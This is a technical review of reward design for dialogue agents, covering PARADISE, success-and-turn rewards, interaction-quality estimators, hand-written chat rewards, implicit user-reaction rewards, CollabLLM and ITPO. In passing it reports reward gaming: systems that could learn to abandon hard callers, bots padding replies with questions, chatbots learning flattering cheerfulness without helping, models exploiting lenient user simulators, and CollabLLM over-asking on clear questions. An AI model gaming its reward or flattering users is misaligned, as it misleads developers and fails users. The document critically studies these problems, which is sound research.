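The weights also didn't transfer equally well to other systems. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests of PARADISE on ELVIS and two other telephone systems, in which formulas fitted on other systems predicted satisfaction much better for TOOT, which gave train times, than for ANNIE, which handled voice dialling. The method failed to distinguish between groups of users. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that researchers by then mostly used PARADISE as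 a baseline for newer methods.

### A bonus for success and a penalty for each turn

Later work on systems that searched for restaurants, hotels or bus times often used a simpler reward:

*R* = 20 × *S* − *T*

where *S* is 1 if the system completes the task and 0 if it fails, and *T* is the number of turns. A success in 8 turns earns 12 points, and a failure in 8 turns loses 8. The bonus usually matters more than the penalty because these conversations tend to be short. In principle, though, a failure after 3 turns (−3) scores higher than a success after 25 (−5), so a system could learn to give up on difficult callers.

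This reward penalizes every turn equally, whether or not the caller minds it. It would have penalized the trained ELVIS for taking more turns, although its callers were more satisfied.

The bigger problem is finding *S*. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) explain in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* that a program can usually compute success only if it knows the user's goal in advance, as it does with simulated users and with paid participants who follow a scenario. A real caller's goal is hidden, so the developer has nothing to check the call against. The system could ask callers whether they got what they wanted, but many would find this intrusive or refuse to answer. Even paid participants gave unreliable answers, so Ultes and colleagues trained the success-based system only on calls where the participant's answer matched the recorded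 goal, a check developers can't make with real callers.

### Interaction quality in place of success

Ultes and colleagues replaced success with an estimate of interaction quality, a rating from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied) that experts give after reading a conversation. Their reward is

*R* = 5 × (*q* − 1) − *T*

where *q* is the estimated rating at the end of the conversation. The highest rating earns the same 20 points as success did, and the lowest earns none.

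Ultes and colleagues trained the estimator on 200 calls from real users of Let's Go, a bus information service. Three experts had rated each of the 4,885 turns, and the estimator learned to predict the median rating. Its 16 inputs included the speech recogniser's confidence, the number of turns and whether the system had just repeated a question. None was the caller's goal, so the result is an intrinsic interaction reward. Averaged across the five ratings, the estimator identified the exact rating 55% of the time, compared with 69% for humans. It was within one point in 89% of cases. Ultes and colleagues consider a one-point error minor, but it changes the reward by the same amount as five turns.

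They tested the reward in simulated conversations about six subjects, including restaurants, hotels and laptops. To imitate a bad telephone line, they corrupted 0%, 15% or 30% of what the system understood. The table shows averages over the six subjects.

| Errors | Reward | Success | Estimated quality (1–5) | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Success | 93.2% | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| 0% | Quality | 92.5% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
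| 15% | Success | 73.0% | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 15% | Quality | 70.7% | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| 30% | Success | 59.5% | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| 30% | Quality | 55.2% | 2.9 | 7.5 |

Without errors, the estimator was an almost perfect substitute for task success as the reward, even though it was trained on bus calls and not on conversations about hotels or laptops. With errors, some systems scored higher on estimated quality but succeeded less often. The clearest case was the Cambridge hotel search at a 15% error rate, where success fell from 79% to 66% while estimated quality rose from 2.7 to 3.2. Ultes and colleagues suggest that a successful call full of misunderstandings feels almost as unpleasant as a failed one, so rewarding satisfaction gives the system less incentive to succeed. They propose combining the two rewards.

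The gains in quality are also less convincing than they look, because the same estimator provided the reward and scored the results. A test in which paid participants called to find a restaurant in Cambridge is more convincing because it included their own ratings. The system trained on success and the one trained on estimated quality succeeded about equally often, but participants were slightly more satisfied with the one trained on quality. Training directly on participants' satisfaction ratings raised satisfaction slightly further.

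The improvement may be partly because the quality-trained system repeated itself less. In one call, the success-trained system asked about the price range three times in a row, then found a restaurant and earned the full bonus for success. The estimator gave that call a 1. However, Cambridge restaurants were the easiest subject in the simulations, so the test with people doesn't show whether the reward would work where the simulated systems had failed.

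In *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains* (2021), Ultes and Maier built a better estimator and again reported higher estimated satisfaction and similar task success in simulations.

### Hand-written rewards for open-ended chat

Open-ended chat has no set task, such as finding a restaurant, so researchers can't check a reward against a success rate. They have to define a good conversation directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) addresses two common faults of chatbots trained to imitate film subtitles. The bots often gave dull replies that ended the conversation, such as "I don't know", and two bots talking to each other could repeat "See you later" indefinitely.

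The researchers wrote three rewards to correct these faults. The first, ease of answering, penalises a reply *a* if it is likely to get a dull response:

*r*₁ = −(average over 8 dull responses *s* of log *p*(*s* | *a*) / length of *s*)

Here *p*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that an ordinary chatbot would answer *a* with *s*. The reward is higher when the dull responses are less likely.

The second, information flow, penalises a speaker for repeating its previous turn:

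*r*₂ = −log cos(*h*₁, *h*₂)

The model represents each of the two turns as a list of numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the cosine measures how similar they are. A similarity of 0.9 gives a reward of about 0.1, and a similarity of 0.3 gives about 1.2.

A bot could satisfy both rewards with surprising nonsense, so the third reward measures coherence. It adds the log probability of the reply given the last two turns to the log probability of the previous turn given the reply, each divided by length. "I don't know" does badly on the second part because it could follow almost anything and therefore says little about what came before. The total reward is

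*r* = 0.25 *r*₁ + 0.25 *r*₂ + 0.5 *r*₃

Two copies of the model talked to each other for up to five turns, and training made the replies that led to high total rewards more likely. After training, simulated conversations lasted an average of 4.48 turns before they became dull or repetitive, compared with 3.40 for an earlier model that chose replies using only a coherence score. The longer conversations are weak evidence of quality because the test ended conversations for much the same faults that the reward penalised. Human judges also compared the two models' output, which was a more independent test.

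| Question | New model better | Earlier model better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which five-turn conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The rewards barely improved single replies but greatly improved whole conversations. This supports judging a reply by what follows it, although the judges read conversations between two bots rather than taking part themselves.

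The model also learned behavior that the rules didn't prevent. In one conversation, the bots kept cycling through "How old are you?", "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel". The penalty for repetition didn't stop them because no bot repeated its own previous turn. The model also tended to end replies with a question, and sometimes changed the subject. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that rewards should ideally come from people.

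### Rewards from users' reactions

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) based some of their rewards on how users behaved in conversation instead of asking them for ratings. They put more than 40 chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. They scored the replies by signals such as how positive the user's messages were, how much the user wrote, how long the conversation lasted and how often the user typed "ha". They also rewarded the bot for staying close to the user's topic and for asking questions. The combined reward gave its seven signals similar weights, from 0.12 to 0.16.

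The question reward was the easiest to game because it depended only on the bot's text. A question word earned 0.5 points and a question mark another 0.5. Bots trained without a penalty for drifting from the original model asked a question in every reply and made every reply as long as the 30-token limit allowed, producing text such as "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting." Adding the penalty kept the language realistic. Paid users rated the bots from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including fluency and empathy. The average total was about 12 out of 35 for the standard method without the penalty and between 14 and 15 with it.

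To find out which signals were useful, the researchers trained a separate bot on each one and kept the penalty. They trained another bot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

| Training signal | Overall quality (1–7) | Total of five ratings (5–35) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 2.47 | 15.40 |
| Bot's questions | 2.29 | 14.71 |
| Words from the user | 2.11 | 13.70 |
| Sentiment improving over time | 2.02 | 13.60 |
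| Conversation length | 2.20 | 13.57 |
| Manual votes | 2.14 | 13.00 |
| User's laughter | 1.96 | 12.98 |
| Similarity to user's message | 1.93 | 12.43 |

Rewarding sentiment worked best, though the margins of error, mostly around 1.6 points on the total, are too wide for a firm ranking. Rewarding manual votes did poorly because users rarely voted. Signals that users give without effort are easier to collect, but the results don't show that they are more accurate. The bot trained to get more words from users didn't reliably do so with new people, perhaps because it had too little training data.

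The combined reward also failed to improve quality ratings, although the bots trained on it got more positive reactions from users than the original model did. Among the three versions trained with the penalty, the one that drew the strongest reactions in its ten best conversations had the lowest total rating. Jaques and colleagues concluded that the signals didn't fully cover what makes a conversation good.

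The bots had learned to be pleasant. When a user wrote "hey, what's up?", one replied that it was "so happy that you're not alone". The bot trained on laughter became the most supportive and cheerful. A friendly tone can improve a chat, but it can also win approval without helping the user. OpenAI faced this problem on a much larger scale with GPT-4o in April 2025.

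## CollabLLM: task success, interactivity and token cost in one reward

CollabLLM rewards an assistant for both task success and how it interacts with the user, so one that is pleasant but writes faulty code still loses reward for the code. Jaques and colleagues' reward could train a chatbot to be cheerful, but it did not measure whether a conversation achieved anything. Researchers from Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech developed CollabLLM, and their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

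Wu and colleagues wanted to correct the habit of guessing. On the project's website, they quote the journalist Casey Newton, who asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to help him buy groceries. He expected it to ask where he lived and which store he used. Instead, it began searching for milk in grocery stores in Des Moines, Iowa.

Wu and colleagues attribute the habit to rewarding each reply separately. A model can then score well for drafting both an article's introduction and its conclusion, even if the two don't fit together.

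### The score for a whole conversation

CollabLLM scores a conversation *t* with a user whose goal is *g* by combining three terms:

*R*(*t*, *g*) = *S*(*t*, *g*) − min(*λ* × tokens, 1) + *J*(*t*)

*S* is the extrinsic reward, for task success. To compute it, the method extracts the final answer from the conversation and compares it with a reference, such as the solution to a math problem. The other two terms are intrinsic. One is a penalty that grows with the number of tokens the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1 point. The other, *J*, is an LLM judge's score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement. Developers can add terms for other qualities, such as clarity.

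The formula needs a reference for every goal, so Wu and colleagues built their three tasks from datasets that already had one.

- **Documents:** The goal is one of 100 articles from the website Medium. Success is the BLEU score, which measures how many words and phrases the finished document shares with the article.
- **Code:** The goal is one of 600 programming problems from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. Success is passing the problem's tests.
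- **Mathematics:** The goal is one of 200 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. An LLM judge compares the final answer with the correct one.

The user simulator then turns a complete problem into a vague request. In one math problem, a point has rectangular coordinates (2, −1, −2), and the task is to find its new rectangular coordinates when one of its spherical angles doubles. The simulated user first asks how to find rectangular coordinates from spherical ones and what happens when the angle doubles, and gives the numbers only in a later message.

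Hiding a known goal from the model is a practical way to train it on hidden goals, but it is less suited to goals that the user hasn't formed yet. Although Wu and colleagues write that their simulated users resemble people with evolving needs, the user in the document task has a finished article in its prompt from the first message, so its goal can't change from an article to a speech halfway through the conversation.

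### Looking ahead by simulation

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which reply deserves the credit. The multiturn-aware reward scores a single reply *m* by what tends to follow it:

MR(*m*) = average of *R*(conversation so far + *m* + continuation, *g*)

In principle, the average covers every way the conversation could continue until it ends. That would take too much computation, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from a few short simulations:

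1. The model writes several replies to the conversation so far.
2. For each reply, the user simulator and the assistant continue the conversation for up to two more turns, where a turn is one message from each of them. They do this three times, with some randomness, so the continuations differ.
3. The formula for *R* scores each of the three conversations, and their average is the reply's reward.
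4. The training algorithm makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

A single reply can therefore require six simulated user messages and six further replies from the assistant, as well as the judge's ratings.

Suppose a user asks for a program without describing the input file. The model writes two replies, one that asks about the file and one that gives a program based on a guess. The simulations might produce the following scores.

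| First reply | Simulation | Success | Interactivity | Token penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Question | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Question | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Guess | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Guess | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Guess | 3 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Asking the question earns an average reward of 1.03 and guessing earns 0.27, so training favours asking. In this invented case, task success alone would have given the same ranking, with averages of 0.67 and 0.33, but the interaction terms more than double the gap.

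Both replies start from the same conversation, which is an advantage over methods that credit every reply in a conversation after it finishes. Those methods can reward a weak reply in a conversation that succeeded because the user was patient or the problem was easy. Wu and colleagues describe their comparison as an estimate of a reply's causal effect, which is fair if they mean the effect on the simulated user.

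CollabLLM prompts its simulator to behave like an ordinary, slightly lazy person who makes vague or incomplete demands at first, mentions preferences, and sometimes makes mistakes, such as typing "climate chnge" or giving the year as 2099 instead of 2009. The simulator is also instructed not to copy from the reference document or answer. It ends the chat when it judges that the goal is met or that the assistant can't help any further. According to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), simulators prompted in this way sometimes accept wrong answers or give away the right one, so a model can learn to exploit them.

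Wu and colleagues also used these scores to build the data for supervised fine-tuning and offline DPO. For each task, they generated 500 conversations averaging about five turns, with GPT-4o as the assistant and GPT-4o-mini as the user. At every turn, they continued the conversation from the highest-scoring reply, using the first simulated turn that had followed it. They used those replies as the examples for supervised fine-tuning.

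With a window of two turns, the reward for an early reply in a five-turn conversation measures the state of the answer two turns later, not at the end. Two turns are enough to capture the benefit of one question, but a reply gets no credit for benefits that come after them.

### What the interactivity judge sees

Wu and colleagues rate interactivity with a three-level rubric, then convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A highly interactive assistant "asks all relevant questions" and clearly addresses the user's needs. A moderately interactive one "asks some relevant questions" but leaves noticeable gaps, and one with low interactivity "asks few relevant questions". In the rubric's example of high interactivity, an assistant asked about climate change checks whether the user wants specific examples or a general overview. The example of low interactivity is the reply "Climate change is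 bad".

CollabLLM calls the intrinsic part of the reward "goal-agnostic", and the goal *g* doesn't appear in that part of the formula. But the judge's prompt contains the target question and the correct answer. The judge rates both interactivity and accuracy in the same response, with instructions to keep the two ratings independent.

That instruction may not be enough. A judge that sees a wrong final answer may give a lower score for how well the assistant addressed the user's needs. More importantly, the target helps the judge decide which questions are relevant. If the hidden problem requires a particular error message, a judge that sees the problem can tell that a question about errors is useful, while a judge without it would have to guess. The interactivity score is therefore not a clean example of a reward computed from the conversation alone, and a developer who applied the rubric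 to real conversations would have no target or answer to put in the prompt.

The judge's interactivity rating also strongly affects the total reward. Success, interactivity and the token penalty can each change the total by at most 1 point, so a conversation that fails the task but gets the top interactivity rating earns as much as an equally long one that succeeds but gets the lowest rating.

On document tasks, the judge's rating can easily outweigh the task score. The best and worst models in the main experiment differ by 6.3 BLEU points out of 100, or 0.063 in the reward. If the rubric's levels are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, moving up one level adds 0.5. In the document training data, the preferred replies had an average reward of 0.312 and the rejected ones 0.246, a gap of 0.066. A rating one level higher in one of the three simulations would add about 0.17. On code and mathematics,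 the gaps were 0.29 and 0.32, close to what one more success in three simulations would add.

### A question about a tokenizer

One of the coding problems shows how the choice of reward changes which reply scores highest. The user asks for a function that tokenizes a text file (splits it into words) using NLTK, a Python library for processing language. The request gives only the function's name and input.

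The untrained model immediately writes a complete program. The program converts the text to lower case, removes punctuation and drops common words such as "the", none of which the user asked for. The simulated user later corrects these assumptions, but the final program still fails because words are missing from its output.

CollabLLM asks which version of NLTK the user has, which tokenizer to use and whether to handle errors, and says it will leave the punctuation alone unless the user objects. The user doesn't know the version, wants the basic word tokenizer and simple error handling, and confirms that the punctuation should stay. CollabLLM then writes a short program that passes every test.

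Wu and colleagues applied their different rewards to the two opening replies:

| Reward | Preferred reply |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the reply, rated by an LLM judge | The program |
| Task success of the reply | Neither; both score zero |
| Task success and interaction terms, for the reply alone | The question, slightly |
| Multiturn-aware reward | The question, by a wide margin |

The helpfulness judge scores the program higher because it looks more complete. A wrong program and no program get the same task-success score, so the interaction terms break the tie in favour of the question, which is shorter and more engaging. In later simulated turns, the question leads to working code, and its advantage is largest when the reward covers two or three future turns.

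The example explains the method well, but it compares a useful question with a particularly bad guess. A simple program without the extra steps might have passed at once, which would have saved the user a message. Two of the assistant's three questions also produced little, since the user couldn't answer the one about the version and left the details of error handling to the assistant. Stating the assumption about punctuation may have helped more than either question, because the user only had to confirm it.

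### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The first used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the second continued from it with PPO. The third used offline DPO, and the fourth continued from it with online DPO. They compared these with the original model (Base) and with the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions and offer suggestions (Proactive Base). The table shows task success and interactivity, each scored from 0 to 100.

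| Model | Documents: BLEU | Documents: interactivity | Code: tests passed | Code: interactivity | Maths: accuracy | Maths: interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 46.0 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 44.0 |
| Proactive Base | 35.0 | 62.0 | 11.0 | 33.7 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 68.0 | 11.7 | 42.0 | 13.5 | 58.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 52.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 82.0 | 12.3 | 46.7 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
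| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92.0 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 60.0 |

Compared with Proactive Base, online DPO raised task success by an average of 18.5% and interactivity by 46.3%, and used 13.3% fewer tokens. These increases are relative, so the rise from 12.5 to 16.5 in mathematics counts as 32%, although it means solving 33 of 200 problems instead of 25. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, if their results were independent. Every trained version beat Proactive Base on all three tasks, which is more convincing than any single figure.

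The increases in interactivity are the largest in the table, but they are weak evidence of better conversations. The paper prints only one interactivity rubric and doesn't describe a separate one for training, so the models were probably tested on the same criteria used to reward them. GPT-4o-mini also simulated the user in both training and testing. A rise from 46 to 92 shows that training can double a score it optimizes. Ultes and colleagues had the same problem when they used one estimator for both the reward and the test result.

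The most interactive version also did best on the task only in mathematics, where online DPO led on both measures. On documents, PPO had the best BLEU score, although both DPO versions were more interactive. On code, PPO passed the most tests but had the lowest interactivity of the four trained versions. Four versions are too few to establish a relationship, but these results give no reason to choose a model by its interactivity score when a task score is available.

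The reward may not account for all of the gains in task success either. GPT-4o wrote the replies in the training data for SFT and offline DPO, and a small model often improves by imitating a much larger one. SFT alone improved on Base by 3.0 points on documents, 2.4 on code and 2.5 on mathematics. Measuring how much the reward contributed at this stage would require a model trained on GPT-4o's replies without selecting them by reward, which the experiment didn't include.

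### Knowing when to ask

Wu and colleagues acknowledge on the project's website that asking isn't always better than answering. Repeated questions waste time if they bring the user no closer to the goal. The multiturn-aware reward is supposed to teach a model when a question is worthwhile, and a test on a different kind of task checked whether it had.

The test used Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, with some ambiguous questions among them. In one story, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents and then goes home. "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to the family leaving the zoo or the grandparents leaving the child. The model should ask for clarification if a question is ambiguous and answer directly if it isn't. Wu and colleagues tested the version of CollabLLM that was trained on code with online DPO and had never been trained on questions like these.

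| Model | Asks about ambiguous questions | Answers clear questions directly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

CollabLLM recognised many more ambiguous questions than GPT-4o, despite being trained only on code. But it also asked for clarification on 27.7% of the clear questions, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o. CollabLLM had the higher average accuracy across the two types of question, 62.6% to 55.5%. GPT-4o did slightly better on F1 score, 56.6 to 55.1, which also takes false alarms into account.

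Which model behaves better depends on how often users' questions are ambiguous. If 10 of every 100 questions are ambiguous, CollabLLM chooses the right action about 70 times and GPT-4o about 88 times. CollabLLM chooses correctly more often only if more than about 38% of questions are ambiguous. That threshold assumes that a wrong guess and a needless question are equally bad. If a wrong guess is twice as bad for the user, the threshold falls to about 24%.

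The tendency to ask too often may come partly from the training tasks. Every simulated user starts with a vague request and has more to reveal, so asking a question usually brings out new information. A model trained this way gets little practice with users who say everything the first time. The rubric also rewards asking, because its top level calls for asking all relevant questions.

### The study with 201 people

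The strongest evidence for CollabLLM comes from a study of 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs. Wu and colleagues paid them $10 per conversation to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an assistant. Each worker was randomly assigned Base, Proactive Base or CollabLLM and didn't know which one they were using.

The participants first picked a topic, such as a futuristic detective story, and answered at least six planning questions about it, so they had a rough idea of what they wanted but no finished text. The instructions told them to share their notes gradually instead of pasting them in all at once. They had to complete at least eight exchanges with the assistant and rate the interaction after every three. At the end, they rated the document and the whole interaction from 1 to 10.

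The headline results are a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction and a 10.4% reduction in time compared with Base. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated the satisfaction figure, but 56.9% of CollabLLM's users rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% of Base's, a difference of exactly 17.6 percentage points. The gap was smaller for ratings of at least "good", which 91.4% of CollabLLM's users and 88.5% of Base's gave.

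The differences in average ratings were much smaller. In an article for Microsoft, Wu and colleagues compare CollabLLM with the better of the two other assistants on each measure. Its documents were rated 0.12 points higher and its interactions 0.14 points higher, and its users finished a task of about 20 minutes 129 seconds sooner. With groups of this size, a difference of 0.12 could easily be due to chance unless the ratings within each group were almost identical.

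The published percentages fit groups of 58 people for CollabLLM and 61 for Base. If those sizes are right, 33 of 58 CollabLLM users rated their document very good, compared with 24 of 61 Base users, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.055). The difference in engagement is clearer, with 37 of 58 (63.8%) finding CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 26 of 61 (42.6%) for Base (*p* ≈ 0.02). The study is therefore stronger evidence that people enjoyed working with CollabLLM than that it helped them write better documents. The participants also graded their own documents, and a pleasant conversation may have made them more generous, which independent readers could have checked.

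The study also required at least eight exchanges, so someone who wanted a quick draft from Base and would have left after two had to stay for at least six more. Base's ratings declined in the later exchanges, while those of the other two assistants rose. The requirement makes sense for a study of longer collaboration, but with it the study can't show whether people would choose to collaborate that long.

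The written comments are more informative about why people liked or disliked each assistant. One person complained that Base "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another said that Proactive Base asked the same questions "over and over". Asking more questions wasn't enough to impress people. Proactive Base was also the slowest of the three, and CollabLLM took 15.6% less time than it did.

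People who liked CollabLLM said that it concentrated on one part of a story at a time and that its questions made them think of things they "never thought of". The comment about its questions suggests that training on fixed, hidden goals also produced some behaviour that helps people form a goal. One user quoted by Wu and colleagues expected a quick summary and was surprised to get questions, but felt that the review then needed less editing.

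Others found its writing bland and said it took extra effort to personalise. One person wanted help with a recent sporting event that the model had no information about, and also had to repeat information they had already given. Blandness is hard to detect with this reward because the document score measures similarity to one article and the rubric covers engagement in conversation, not writing quality. A repeated question adds a few tokens, but a judge who overlooked the repetition might still count the question as relevant.

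*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about how far the result would carry over to other models. In its study with 283 people, a smaller assistant trained with a similarly prompted simulator won only 51% of comparisons with its untrained version.

### Which part of the reward produced the gains

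CollabLLM differs from ordinary preference training by looking ahead to later turns and adding interaction terms to task success. Wu and colleagues separated these effects with an ablation, which removes parts of a method to find out what each contributes. They trained models on the document task with six different rewards. Three scored only the immediate reply: helpfulness as rated by a judge, task success alone, and task success with the interaction terms. The other three were multiturn-aware rewards with lookaheads of one, two or three turns.

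Setting aside the helpfulness judge, the experiment covers half of the possible combinations.

| | Task success only | Task success and interaction terms | Interaction terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reply | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Look-ahead | Not tested | Tested | Not tested |

Wu and colleagues report that looking ahead improved BLEU, interactivity and token use compared with the immediate rewards, and that longer windows generally worked better. They chose a window of two turns to balance these gains against the computation that simulation requires. The comparison in the middle column supports the finding that looking ahead helps, because the two rewards contain the same terms and differ only in look-ahead.

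The improvement in task success was small, however. Wu and colleagues report BLEU scores between about 36.5 and 37.3 for all six rewards, while interactivity varied far more, from about 54 to 70. Even the lowest of the six BLEU scores was above Base's 32.2, which suggests that most of the gain on documents came from something the six training runs had in common. The comparison with Base is rough, since the interactivity scores in the ablation are lower than those of the best models in the main experiment and the conditions may have differed.

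No run kept the look-ahead but removed the interactivity and token-cost terms, so the experiment can't show whether those terms added anything to task success beyond what look-ahead with a task-success reward alone would have achieved. The simpler reward might do well, since Zhang, Knox and Choi had already improved their models by ranking clarifying questions by their outcomes alone.

The best argument for the interaction terms is that task success often doesn't show which of two replies is better. Offline DPO, the starting point for online DPO, passed the tests on only 12.3% of coding problems. If every simulated conversation had that chance of success, two replies with three simulations each would both fail every time in about 45% of comparisons, and only interactivity and token cost would decide which reply wins. The true share is probably higher, because some problems are too hard for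 the model whatever it says first.

This could help, as it did with the tokenizer, where the interaction terms gave a higher score to the reply that led to working code. It could also teach the model to be brief and engaging about problems it cannot solve. The missing run would show which effect is stronger. A developer could now do this run fairly easily, since verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, includes a version of CollabLLM that trains with GRPO. The example in verl's *Recipe* (2025) gives accuracy and interactivity a weight of 1 each and the number of tokens a small negative weight, and developers can change or remove any of them.

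Removing accuracy instead would test whether the interaction terms can replace task success. For a fair test, the developer would also have to remove the target question and the correct answer from the judge's prompt and measure the results with something other than the interactivity rubric.

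## Token cost as a reward in CollabLLM and ITPO

The token penalty is the only part of CollabLLM's reward that needs neither a judge nor a record of the user's goal. A program can count tokens with little compute and get the same result every time. The penalty would be useless as the only reward, because an empty reply would score best. Its effect on the model depends on its size relative to the other terms.

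### What a token count measures

A thousand tokens of English is about 750 words, which most adults can read in about three minutes but would need 15 minutes or more to type. CollabLLM's formula penalizes every token equally, whether the user reads it or writes it. A 500-token reply therefore adds five times the penalty of a 100-token user message, although the reply takes about as long to read as the message takes to type, roughly a minute and a half.

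The token count also serves as a measure of computation, since a model generates its replies one token at a time. This measure is rough too, because a model that reasons privately before it replies uses computation on text that nobody reads, and each new turn may require it to process the earlier conversation again.

The token count doesn't measure how much thought a message requires from the user. Someone writing a wedding speech could need ten minutes to answer a short question like "What do you most want people to remember about her?" PPP, by contrast, penalizes questions according to their kind. Counting tokens also penalizes the finished speech just as it penalizes filler, and if the assistant reprints the whole draft after every small change, each copy adds to the penalty even if the user skims it.

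CollabLLM's own results suggest that using fewer tokens doesn't always save the user time. In the simulated document task, Proactive Base, the model prompted to ask questions, generated 2,180 tokens per conversation, while Base generated 2,490. But in the study with people, users took about 6% longer with Proactive Base than with Base, calculated from the published percentages. The comparison is rough because the writing tasks were different. Wu and colleagues attribute the lost time to unnecessary questions. Such questions use few tokens but still make the user stop, read and type.

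### The arithmetic of CollabLLM's penalty

Wu and colleagues set the factor at 0.0001 per token for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics, and capped the penalty at 1. The table compares the length at which the penalty reaches that cap with the average length of the test conversations, across all six models.

| Task | Factor | Tokens at the cap | Average tokens in tests | Penalty at those averages |
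|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 2,000–2,490 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Code | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 1,310–1,590 | 0.66–0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 2,370–3,400 | 1 (capped) |

If the last row is accurate, a typical mathematics conversation was already past the penalty's cap, so cutting it from 3,400 tokens to 2,370 would not have increased the reward.

That conclusion is premature because the two counts cover different text. The averages count everything the model generated in complete test conversations. The penalty, as Wu and colleagues define it, counts what the user reads and writes, and in training it applies to a conversation that stops at most two turns after the reply being scored. Including the user's messages raises the penalty's count, and stopping early lowers it.

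The published training data shows that the penalty was below its cap of 1 in at least some of the mathematics conversations, and probably in a good many. The preferred replies had an average reward of 0.863 with a standard deviation of 0.524. If the penalty had always been 1, every reward would have been between −1 and 1, and numbers in that range with an average of 0.863 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.505. However, GPT-4o wrote these replies, and the smaller Llama model may have hit the cap more often when it generated its own conversations during online training.

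Wu and colleagues say they chose a lower factor for documents because document lengths vary a lot and would otherwise easily reach the cap. By the same reasoning, the factor for mathematics looks too high, since every model they tested produced longer conversations for mathematics than for documents.

Below the cap, the factor determines how much reward saving a token earns relative to task success. Online DPO used 200 fewer tokens per coding conversation than Proactive Base, worth 0.10 in reward, and its pass rate was 2 points higher, worth 0.02. The shorter conversations therefore added five times as much reward as the higher pass rate, assuming the penalty counted the same text as the test did. On documents, 180 fewer tokens and 1.8 more BLEU points were each worth 0.018.

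The public recipe in verl, which CollabLLM's first author, Shirley Wu, helped write, uses a smaller token penalty than the paper. Its example trains on mathematics but subtracts only 0.0001 per token, so 1,000 tokens would remove a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, compared with half under the paper's factor. Conversations of 2,370 to 3,400 tokens would lose between 0.24 and 0.34, and shortening them would still increase the reward. The recipe's instructions mention no cap on the penalty.

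The lower factor doesn't always weaken the penalty. The recipe uses GRPO, which normally divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. When the replies to a prompt differ only in length, this division cancels the factor, so training favours shorter replies as strongly at 0.0001 as at 0.0005.

### ITPO: task score and token cost without interactivity

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, kept two of CollabLLM's three terms and dropped the interactivity rating. Their method, ITPO, maximises

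*score* = *R* − *γ* × *N*

where *R* is the task score from 0 to 1, *N* is the number of tokens the model writes and *γ* is the price of a token. The user's own text is free. Interactivity didn't disappear from the experiment entirely, because in mathematics and document writing the model's instructions still told it to be "helpful, proactive, and highly interactive" and to ask for clarification when a request was unclear.

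The main contribution is a way to share out *R* among the turns. CollabLLM simulates several continuations of each reply to find out what it leads to. ITPO lets each conversation run once and trains a second model, here called the scorer, to work out which turns deserve credit. The scorer starts as a copy of the assistant. For turn *k*, it computes

*e*ₖ = *β* × Σ log(*p*(token) / *p*₀(token))

The sum covers the tokens in that turn, *p* is the probability the scorer gives each token, *p*₀ is the probability a fixed reference model gives it, and *β* is a constant. Training adjusts the scorer until the total of *e*ₖ over all turns predicts *R*. Wording typical of successful conversations becomes more probable under the scorer than under the reference model, so turns that contain it get a high *e*ₖ.

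These values drift in scale during training, so the preferred version, Norm-ITPO, uses them only to divide up the real score:

*reward*ₖ = *R* × exp(*e*ₖ / *η*) / Σⱼ exp(*e*ⱼ / *η*)

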